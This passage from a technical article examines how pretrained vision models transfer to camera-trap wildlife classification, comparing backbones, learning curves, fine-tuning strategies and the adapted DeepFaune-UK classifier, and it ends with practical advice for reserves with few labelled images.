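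On 50 further cameras, the recommended method averaged 79.8%. Calibration raised this to 83.7%, weight interpolation to 83.2%, and choosing among earlier models to 86.1%, close to the 87.0% of a model trained on data from every period. However, the researchers chose the calibration constant, the interpolation ratio and the earlier model by accuracy on the future test pictures. Picking the best of many models this way also favors those that scored well by chance. The reported gains are therefore upper limits, and an ecologist without future labels should expect smaller ones.

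Knowing when to update at all is equally hard. At eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, the researchers stopped updating at different points and tested each model on the remaining periods. Models adapted to the first quarter of the periods averaged 73.1% accuracy, below the unadapted model's 76.2%. Accuracy rose to 77.8% after half the periods and 82.7% after three-quarters. These averages cover different test periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that updating early on a few months of data can reduce accuracy.

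In another test, the researchers selected equal numbers of cases in which an update helped and in which it hurt. Where it helped, the updated model averaged 89.6% and the old one 64.6%. Where it hurt, the updated model averaged 65.3% and the old one 86.2%. Choosing the wrong model lowered the average score by more than 20 points. Two simple rules, based on the model's confidence and on how far the new pictures' features lay from those of known species, were right only 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance.

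Confidence was somewhat more useful for predicting whether BioCLIP 2 would work at a new site. The model tended to be more accurate at sites where its confidence was higher, but there were many exceptions. Labelling a small sample of images from each new camera is a safer test.

### Choosing a backbone for wildlife

Engineers often choose a backbone by its accuracy on ImageNet. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested how well this works for ecology by training simple classifiers on features from 46 frozen pretrained vision models. Its nine tasks include identifying species in camera-trap pictures, recognising individual beluga whales and naming pressed plants. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the average score on these tasks was 0.55 across all 46 models and 0.42 among those with more than 75% accuracy on ImageNet. Among these stronger models, the correlation was below 0.25 on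 three of the tasks, including the iWildCam camera traps.

The table shows some of the results for iWildCam. The two BioCLIP models specialise in biology.

| Frozen backbone | ImageNet accuracy (%) | iWildCam macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 29.3 |
| SigLIP | 87.8 | 25.7 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 30.5 |
| AIMv2 | 86.7 | 20.5 |
| CLIP | 83.9 | 23.2 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 24.7 |
| BioCLIP | 58.5 | 17.2 |

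DINOv2 and AIMv2 have the same accuracy on ImageNet but differ by 10 points on the camera traps. BioCLIP 2, a model specialized for biology, does slightly better on the camera traps than CLIP despite a lower ImageNet score, but worse than the general-purpose DINOv2.

Restricting the comparison to models above 75% narrows the range of ImageNet scores, so other differences between models have more influence on the ranking. This would cause some of the fall in correlation even if the relationship between the two scores were the same for weak and strong models. The correlation of 0.42 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.65. ImageNet accuracy is still useful for ruling out weak backbones, but an engineer choosing among strong ones should test a few on pictures from the cameras in question. The ranking might also change after fine-tuning, which Stevens did not test.

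ImageNet's animal pictures misrepresent nature. Many are mislabelled, and a large share of the mammals are dogs and cats. In the 2025 workshop paper *ImageNet Misrepresents Biodiversity, But Does It Matter For Pretraining?*, Iyer, Rolnick and colleagues investigated why pretraining on these pictures still helps. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on animal photographs from iNaturalist and compared them with networks trained from scratch. Pretraining helped with most bird species, but species with many correctly labelled ImageNet pictures benefited no more than species with none. The gains were also about the same for mammals, birds, insects and other broad groups.

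The researchers then pretrained networks on different parts of ImageNet. Using all 1,000 classes gave by far the highest accuracy. For a given number of classes, animals worked better than objects. The 398 animal classes did about as well as the 602 other classes, and even those were better than no pretraining. Random mixtures that were about 40% animals did no better than objects alone. Iyer and colleagues suggest that a varied pretraining set leads a network to learn general features, while an animals-only set leads it to learn features specific to animals.

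This result fits fairly well with Ramanujan and colleagues' finding that pretraining on pictures of animals or objects gave about the same effective robustness on iWildCam, with slightly higher scores for animals. Relevant pretraining pictures may make a classifier more accurate without reducing its relative loss at new cameras. The workshop study can't confirm this because its test pictures were iNaturalist photographs, which people take from many places and usually frame around the animal.

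### What changes in the field

Benchmarks often supply information that a field team may lack. StreamTrap gives each model a list of the species at the site. When Jeon and colleagues replaced that list with all 1,096 classes in the benchmark, the unadapted BioCLIP 2's average accuracy at ten cameras fell from 82.5% to 37.8%, so much of its accuracy had come from ecologists' knowledge of the local fauna. The version updated with LoRA and the balanced loss fell only from 83.7% to 76.7%. Adaptation therefore added about 1 point with the site's species list and 39 points without it.

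Rare species had the opposite effect. StreamTrap's main scores leave out any species with fewer than ten pictures in a period. Adding these species to the test at the same ten cameras, with the species list restored, lowered the unadapted model's score to 73.1% and the updated model's to 73.4%. The model trained on data from every period fell from 88.3% to 66.8%, below the unadapted one. The researchers suspect that it had adapted too closely to the common species. A high average can therefore hide a loss of accuracy on rare species, which matter most for conservation.

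StreamTrap also excludes pictures in which MegaDetector did not find an animal with high confidence. In the field, a missed animal is an error. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested four complete systems that a reserve might use to alert rangers. The test pictures came from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, and were taken by projects that had contributed nothing to the training of his main system, DeepFaune-SSA. This system combines MegaDetector with a DINOv3 backbone fine-tuned on 52,292 pictures of African animals. Two others were YOLO detectors, which find and name animals in one step, trained on the same regional collection. The fourth, SpeciesNet, combines MegaDetector with a classifier that Google trained on more than 65 million pictures from around the world.

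| System | Found an animal (%) | Named the species correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 98.4 | 90.1 |
| SpeciesNet | 97.7 | 53.0 |
| YOLOv10x | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| YOLO26x | 75.5 | 54.7 |

The systems with similar totals failed in different ways. The YOLO detectors missed the animal in about a quarter of the pictures. SpeciesNet found nearly all the animals but gave a species name in only 57% of pictures, and 93.6% of those names were right. In another 31.7% it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as errors because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. The broader labels might be good enough for a survey of whether large animals use a waterhole.

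DeepFaune-SSA's accuracy was between 89.4% and 91.3% in desert, savanna and woodland, so a well-adapted system can work at many new sites. The two-stage design alone may not account for its 35-point lead over the YOLO detectors. When the YOLO detectors found an animal, they named it correctly 72% of the time, compared with about 92% for DeepFaune-SSA. If YOLOv10x had found as many animals as DeepFaune-SSA but still named 72% of them correctly, it would have scored about 71%. The remaining 19 points come from better naming, which several differences could explain. DeepFaune-SSA has a larger pretraining set behind its backbone, a separate network for classification, and a detector that processes pictures at twice the width. It also differs from SpeciesNet in training data, network and list of possible labels, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them. An ecologist can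 use these results to choose a system for similar reserves in Africa, but not to work out how much of DeepFaune-SSA's accuracy there comes from the pretrained backbone.

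## When labelled data are scarce

The African wildlife system in the last section learned from 52,292 labelled pictures. Many reserves have only a few hundred, so their staff have to decide whether to label more or rely on a pretrained model.

A learning curve helps with that decision. It plots a classifier's score against the number of labelled examples in its training set. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, fit such curves for chest X-rays with

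**score(n) = α − β / n^γ,**

where n is the number of examples, α is the plateau the score approaches, β determines how far below it the curve starts, and γ determines how fast the curve closes the gap.

Suppose that a network trained on n labelled examples scores α − βn^(−γ), and that a pretrained network and one trained from scratch share α = 0.95 and γ = 0.5, but β is 0.3 for the first and 1.5 for the second. With 25 examples, they score 0.89 and 0.65. With 2,500, they score 0.944 and 0.92, so the advantage of pretraining shrinks from 24 points to 2.4. Pretraining supplies features that the network trained from scratch has to learn from the task data, which it can do when it has enough examples.

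The advantage of pretraining lasts if the learning curves for pretrained and from-scratch networks have different plateaus. This is more likely under a distribution shift, because adding daytime pictures, for example, doesn't show a network what animals look like at night. On iWildCam, networks trained from scratch were less robust than pretrained ones even with about 130,000 labelled pictures. A learning curve from ordinary test data can therefore make pretraining look less useful than it is at new camera sites.

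### When training from scratch catches up

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared linear probing, fine-tuning and training from scratch for 16 networks on 12 image datasets. Fine-tuning beat linear probing in 179 of the 192 network-dataset combinations and beat training from scratch in 189. But on two datasets the advantage over training from scratch was small. The best network scored 93.3% on car models after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch, and 89.0% and 88.8% on aircraft. ImageNet has more car pictures than the car dataset, but only 10 car classes compared with 196. Features learned from ImageNet may therefore omit the details that separate one car model from another.

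The researchers then trained one network, Inception v4, on smaller samples. With between 47 and 800 images in total, probing matched or beat fine-tuning. With more images, fine-tuning was better, and on aircraft, training from scratch caught up with fine-tuning at 1,600 images, or 16 per class. Kumar and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning wins beyond about 30 examples per class, but this is only a rough guide. Fine-tuning helped substantially on a flower dataset with 20 training images per class, but had no significant advantage on Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects with 30 per class. The researchers also chose the training settings using a large validation set, which a team with so few labels would not have.

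The choice of backbone matters most when the backbone stays frozen. Some common pretraining settings, such as dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but together they changed the usefulness of the frozen features about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing between backbones from different developers.

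He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, found a similar crossover in object detection. They trained the same detector from ImageNet weights and from random weights on different amounts of COCO, a dataset of images of everyday scenes. They chose the settings to suit the pretrained detector and trained the randomly initialised one for longer. The scores are average precision, out of 100.

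| COCO training images | From ImageNet weights | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Training from scratch kept up with pretraining when there were at least 10,000 images, but fell well behind with fewer. With 1,000 images, the detector trained from scratch fit the training images as well as the pretrained one did, so the problem was overfitting rather than slow learning. Tuning the settings for training from scratch raised its score only to 5.4.

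The benefit of pretraining depends on more than the number of images. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, training from scratch reached 77.6 and the pretrained detector 82.7, even with about 15,000 training images. VOC pictures have 2.3 labelled objects on average, while COCO pictures have about seven. The VOC set therefore has roughly 35,000 objects, compared with 70,000 in the 10,000 COCO pictures and 25,000 in the 3,500. By object count, the VOC result is consistent with the COCO results, although VOC also has fewer categories. Similarly, a thousand camera-trap pictures of one deer in front of one bush contain less information than a thousand varied pictures.

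Both studies show when training from scratch catches up with pretraining on data similar to the training set. Neither study tested its models under a distribution shift, so they don't show whether a model trained from scratch is as robust.

### Ten to a thousand images per species

Shahinfar, Meek and Falzon (2020), in *How many images do I need?*, measured learning curves for camera traps in Australia, the Serengeti and Wisconsin. For each region they used six common species, a class for empty pictures and one for all other animals. They trained six ImageNet-pretrained networks on 10, 20, 50, 150, 500 or 1,000 images per class and tested them on 250 others. Their summary formula for recall is

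**recall ≈ 0.32 + 0.09 × ln(images per class).**

The formula predicts a recall of 53% for 10 images, 77% for 150 and 94% for 1,000. Each doubling adds about 6 points, so going from 500 to 1,000 images helps only as much as going from 10 to 20. The formula is only a rough planning aid. It explains about half the variation in recall, and it has no plateau, so it predicts recall above 100% beyond about 1,900 images. The researchers saw improvement slow after 150 images per class and found no substantial gain after 500.

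The study also reports an average accuracy of 94% and an average recall of 72%. The accuracy is misleadingly high because, for each species, it includes every picture of another class that the network correctly rejects. With eight equally common classes, a network that never reports a given species would still score 87.5% for that species.

Training only the last layers did at least as well as training the whole network. Wisconsin had the lowest scores at every sample size, probably because most of its pictures show small animals at night. More pictures of the same quality might not have closed that gap.

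Shahinfar and colleagues tested the networks only on the sites that supplied the training images, and they warn against applying the results to new sites. Their recommendation of 150 to 500 images per species therefore applies to long-term monitoring at fixed cameras.

### A medical case where transfer helped little

Medical images differ much more from ImageNet. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. With about 200,000 images, a ResNet-50 reached 96.7% when training started from ImageNet weights and 96.4% when it started from random weights. Results on chest X-rays were mixed.

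Raghu and colleagues give two main reasons. Standard ImageNet networks have to separate 1,000 classes, so they are larger than necessary for these tasks, where a diagnosis may have five or fewer. The useful features also differ. An ImageNet picture usually has one main subject, while the signs of eye disease can be tiny red dots. When they compared each layer before and after training, they found substantial reuse of pretrained features only in the lowest layers.

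The experiment with 5,000 images supports the point about size. Pretraining raised the ResNet-50's AUC from 92.2% to 94.6%, but it raised the AUC of a network with about a third as many weights only from 93.6% to 93.9%. The smaller network trained from scratch came within one percentage point of the pretrained ResNet-50. Part of the apparent benefit of transfer is that it compensates for using too large a network.

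Later medical results are more favourable to pretraining. *nnFoundation* (2026), which introduces pretrained models for three-dimensional scans, reports that with only ten training cases, these models score an average of 3 points higher than models trained from scratch on how well the predicted outline of an organ or tumour overlaps the correct one. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, found average accuracy gains of 5 to 18 points on four retinal tasks.

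In the retinal study, the gains from pretraining did not shrink as datasets grew. The smallest dataset, with 2,264 images, gained 10.7 points, and the two largest, each with more than 114,000, gained 9.1 and 18.4. The tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures don't isolate the effect of dataset size. Short training may also have held back the networks trained from scratch. On the smallest dataset, 100 epochs in batches of 256 images gave fewer than 900 weight updates, while Kornblith and colleagues' networks needed about 19,500 on average to approach their best accuracy from scratch. Short training can't fully explain the gains, since the largest datasets allowed tens of thousands of updates. The retinal study also included transformers, which lost more from starting with random weights than some convolutional networks did.

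### DeepFaune-UK: a tenth of the data

*Standing on Open Shoulders* provides the most direct evidence on wildlife at other sites. In it, Fergus adapted DeepFaune, an open French classifier, to 28 British classes. DeepFaune has only one class for all squirrels, but British conservationists need to separate the protected red squirrel from the invasive grey.

DeepFaune-UK uses MegaDetector to find animals and a vision transformer to classify them. Fergus replaced DeepFaune's head with a randomly initialised one and trained only that head for five epochs on up to 42,719 crops. He then also trained the last 4 of the backbone's 24 blocks at a low learning rate. This is linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) with most of the backbone frozen. He sampled rare classes more often during training.

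The test pictures came from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project. Of the 21,640 candidate pictures, 1,039 were exact copies of pictures in Fergus's archive, so he removed every sequence that contained a copy. That left 20,212 pictures, covering 14 of the 28 classes and including 2,857 without an animal. Some may still come from cameras that supplied training pictures. A stricter subset has 1,850 pictures from 26 contributors with no known overlap.

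Fergus scored each model in two ways because the models' lists of species differ. Strict scoring requires the exact species. Like-for-like scoring accepts any answer that is correct at DeepFaune's level of detail, so "squirrel" is correct for a grey squirrel. Both methods count an empty picture as correct if the model reports no animal.

| Model | Strict accuracy (%) | Like-for-like accuracy (%) | Like-for-like accuracy, stricter subset (%) |
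|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK 1.2, adapted from the older DeepFaune | 88.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.3, adapted from the newer DeepFaune | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| The newer DeepFaune, unadapted | 56.5 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0 | 73.4 | 79.1 |

Adaptation made the model's labels more useful without making it better at recognising animals. Under strict scoring, the adapted model scored more than 30 points higher than the unadapted DeepFaune, mostly because DeepFaune has no exact name for several of the species. Under like-for-like scoring, the unadapted model was slightly ahead, but that lead was uncertain when Fergus allowed for differences between contributors. The three DeepFaune models did not differ significantly on the stricter subset, though it is too small to reveal differences of a point or two.

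For the learning curve, Fergus trained the classifier on random samples of the crops, with three runs per setting. The older starting model has a DINOv2 backbone, and the newer one has a DINOv3 backbone. The macro F1 scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1 and use like-for-like scoring on the MammalWeb pictures.

| Starting model | Training crops | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 | Training time (minutes) |
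|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older (DINOv2) | 4,270 (10%) | 88.7 | 0.838 | 22 |
| Older (DINOv2) | 10,681 (25%) | 88.8 | 0.843 | 21 |
| Older (DINOv2) | 21,360 (50%) | 88.2 | 0.838 | 31 |
| Older (DINOv2) | 42,719 (100%) | 87.9 | 0.839 | 44 |
| Newer (DINOv3) | 4,270 (10%) | 90.1 | 0.846 | 46 |
| Newer (DINOv3) | 42,719 (100%) | 90.3 | 0.857 | 91 |

With the older model, ten times as many crops made no detectable difference. The smallest sample averaged about 150 crops per class, and training on it took 22 minutes and less than 4 GB of memory on one graphics card. Switching to the newer model helped more, raising macro F1 by 0.008 with a tenth of the crops and by 0.018 with all of them. The extra crops raised the newer model's macro F1 from 0.846 to 0.857. On the stricter subset, however, the two starting models were equally accurate. They differ in input resolution and possibly in training data,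 so the backbone may not be the only cause of the gain on the full test set.

The flat curve contrasts with a result Fergus cites from Schneider and colleagues' Canadian study, in which average recall was 75% for classes with fewer than 500 training images and 97% for those with more than 1,000. But the older networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while DeepFaune had already trained on European wildlife, including many of the species in the British test. Some of the 4,270 crops were therefore needed only to connect what it had already learned to new labels. The experiment doesn't show how well a general model such as DINOv2 would do with 150 crops per species. Running the same procedure from the original DINOv2 weights would show this.

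The curve may also have been flatter because most of the backbone stayed frozen, which limited what extra crops could change, and because the extra crops came from the same archive as the first ones, which added more volume than variety. The figure of 150 is an average. The samples kept the original class proportions, so a class with 200 crops in the full set had only 20 in the smallest. Some of the rarer British species that motivated the project, such as capercaillie and curlew, do not appear in the test.

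Macro F1 also depends heavily on a few pictures here. Muntjac and red squirrels each have three test pictures, all from one sequence, yet each species counts for a fourteenth of the average. DeepFaune-UK 1.2 scored 0 on muntjac. It scored 1 on red squirrels because "grey squirrel" counted as correct for a red squirrel under like-for-like scoring. Without these two species, its macro F1 would be about 0.91 instead of 0.85.

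### Errors that remained with all the crops

DeepFaune-UK 1.2, trained on every available crop, still labelled 407 pictures of roe deer as fallow deer. Starting from the newer model reduced this to 126 but increased the number labelled as muntjac to 203.

Both versions reported an animal in the same 848 of the 2,857 empty pictures. These errors begin when MegaDetector draws a box around a piece of bark or a bush. The classifier then has to choose an animal because it has no class for "empty", and training it on more crops of animals doesn't change that. Raising MegaDetector's confidence threshold reduced these false alarms but made it miss more real animals. Fergus suggests adding misleading empty pictures to the detector's training data or an "empty" class to the classifier.

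Both versions also labelled all three pictures of red squirrels as grey squirrels, although the F1 score for each species had been 0.99 on new crops from the training sites. Three pictures from one sequence are too few to estimate an error rate, but a trap or feeder that acts on this label could harm a protected animal. Fergus recommends first testing with local pictures of red squirrels, and acting only on very confident predictions.

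### A reserve with 150 crops per species

Suppose a reserve has 150 labelled crops of each of ten species, spread over 20 cameras, and is installing cameras at new sites. Staff can decide how to test the model before training it. DeepFaune-UK scored about 0.99 on new crops from its training sites and about 0.85 on MammalWeb, so testing on a random split of the crops would greatly overestimate performance at the new sites.

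The engineer can instead split the 20 cameras into four groups of five. In each of four rounds, the engineer trains a model on three groups and tests it on the remaining one, so every crop is used to test a model that has not trained on its camera. This gives 150 test crops per species. If recall is 80%, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, or more if many crops come from the same bursts. Holding out a single group would leave only about 38 test crops per species and a standard error of at least 6 points, which is too large to distinguish similar methods.

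The final test should use a random sample of perhaps 1,000 whole pictures from the new sites, including empty ones. Testing only on crops would leave out animals that the detector missed and false alarms like the 848 above. Staff should label this sample early but not use it for training or for choosing a method or threshold. Rare species may need a separate sample.

The easiest option to try is a model that needs no training. The engineer can give BioCLIP 2 a list of the local species and also run any existing regional classifier. BioCLIP 2's accuracy varied widely between StreamTrap's cameras, so the reserve can't assume it will work. If one of these models is accurate enough for every species that matters, the reserve can use it as is.

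The next option is to freeze a backbone and fit a linear head to its features. This takes minutes, and both a general backbone such as DINOv3 and one from a regional wildlife model are worth trying. For light fine-tuning, the engineer starts from the resulting head and trains only a low-rank update or the last few blocks, at a low learning rate and with several random seeds. Results from Kornblith and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning should do better with 150 examples per class on familiar data, but results from Kumar and colleagues suggest that the frozen backbone may do better at very different sites. The reserve should therefore adopt the fine-tuned model only if it outperforms the frozen backbone across the held-out cameras.

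Full fine-tuning is a poor first choice. In Hwang and colleagues' benchmark, fine-tuning web-scale models on small datasets destroyed much of their robustness. In StreamTrap, even careful updates on the first few months of pictures lowered average accuracy.

The engineer can then plot a learning curve for the held-out cameras to see whether more labels are worthwhile. Each round has about 112 training crops per species, so the engineer can also train on 56 and on 28. Here are two possible results.

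| Macro F1 at held-out cameras | 28 crops | 56 crops | 112 crops | Likely score with 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve A | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | about 0.775 |
| Reserve B | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.75 | about 0.80 |

At reserve A, each doubling of the labelled data adds half as much as the one before, and the next would add about half a point, so labelling more data of the same kind would be hard to justify. At reserve B, another doubling would probably add about 5 points, which could be worth the work if the current model misses too many animals.

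Such forecasts are useful but can be wrong. Nechaev and colleagues fit their curves to results from frozen X-ray models trained on 5 to 50 positive cases and found that the forecasts improved quickly up to about 50 to 100 cases. But for collapsed lung tissue, their best-known type of forecast predicted that 67 cases would be enough for an AUC of 0.90, while the measured AUC with all the available cases was 0.81. Their test images also came from the same source as the training data.

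The reserve should also check whether it needs more pictures or more places. The engineer can train on 56 crops per species from seven cameras, then on 56 per species from all 15 training cameras. If the second model is clearly better at the held-out cameras, staff should label a few pictures from each of many sites. If neither more pictures nor more places helps, they should look at the errors before labelling anything. The amount of work also depends on the species. To find 150 pictures of an animal that appears in one picture in a thousand, someone has to search about 150,000 pictures, though a detector or a rough classifier can shorten the search.

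### When transfer is the wrong remedy or not enough

A better backbone doesn't correct biased labels. If nearly all the goose crops come from one lakeside camera, the reserve needs pictures of geese in other places and of other animals at the lake. Even a small balanced set can help, as when CLIP learned to recognise hair colour from the 64 edited portraits. Consistent labelling mistakes are harder to notice, because if the test set contains the same mistakes, the model's errors are counted as correct. When Fergus examined 48 of the supposedly empty pictures in which DeepFaune-UK had reported an animal, he found real animals in at least five.

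A classifier also cannot identify a species that is missing from its list of classes. The unadapted DeepFaune has no muntjac class, so it was certain to get muntjac pictures wrong, however good its features were. Adding a class may not be enough, because DeepFaune-UK 1.3 has a muntjac class and wrongly labelled 242 test pictures as muntjac when none of them showed one. The reserve needs examples of each new species, examples of the animals that resemble it, and a way to send uncertain pictures to a person.

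Transfer is least dependable when the images look unlike anything in pretraining. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, found that frozen DINOv3 features worked well on many medical tasks, sometimes better than features from medical models. They worked less well on microscope slides of tissue, electron-microscope images and PET scans, which map the uptake of a radioactive tracer. Larger versions of DINOv3 did not reliably do better, so choosing a bigger general model may not solve the problem.

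A backbone pretrained on the right kind of image can help much more. Nechaev and colleagues found that a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.85 for lung scarring, while XraySigLIP, pretrained on X-rays and text, reached 0.99. They forecast that the ResNet-50 would need 2,545 positive cases to reach an AUC of 0.90 and that XraySigLIP would need 8. This contrast overstates what a new hospital should expect, because the two models also differ in design and XraySigLIP's pretraining may have included reports on some of the same X-rays.
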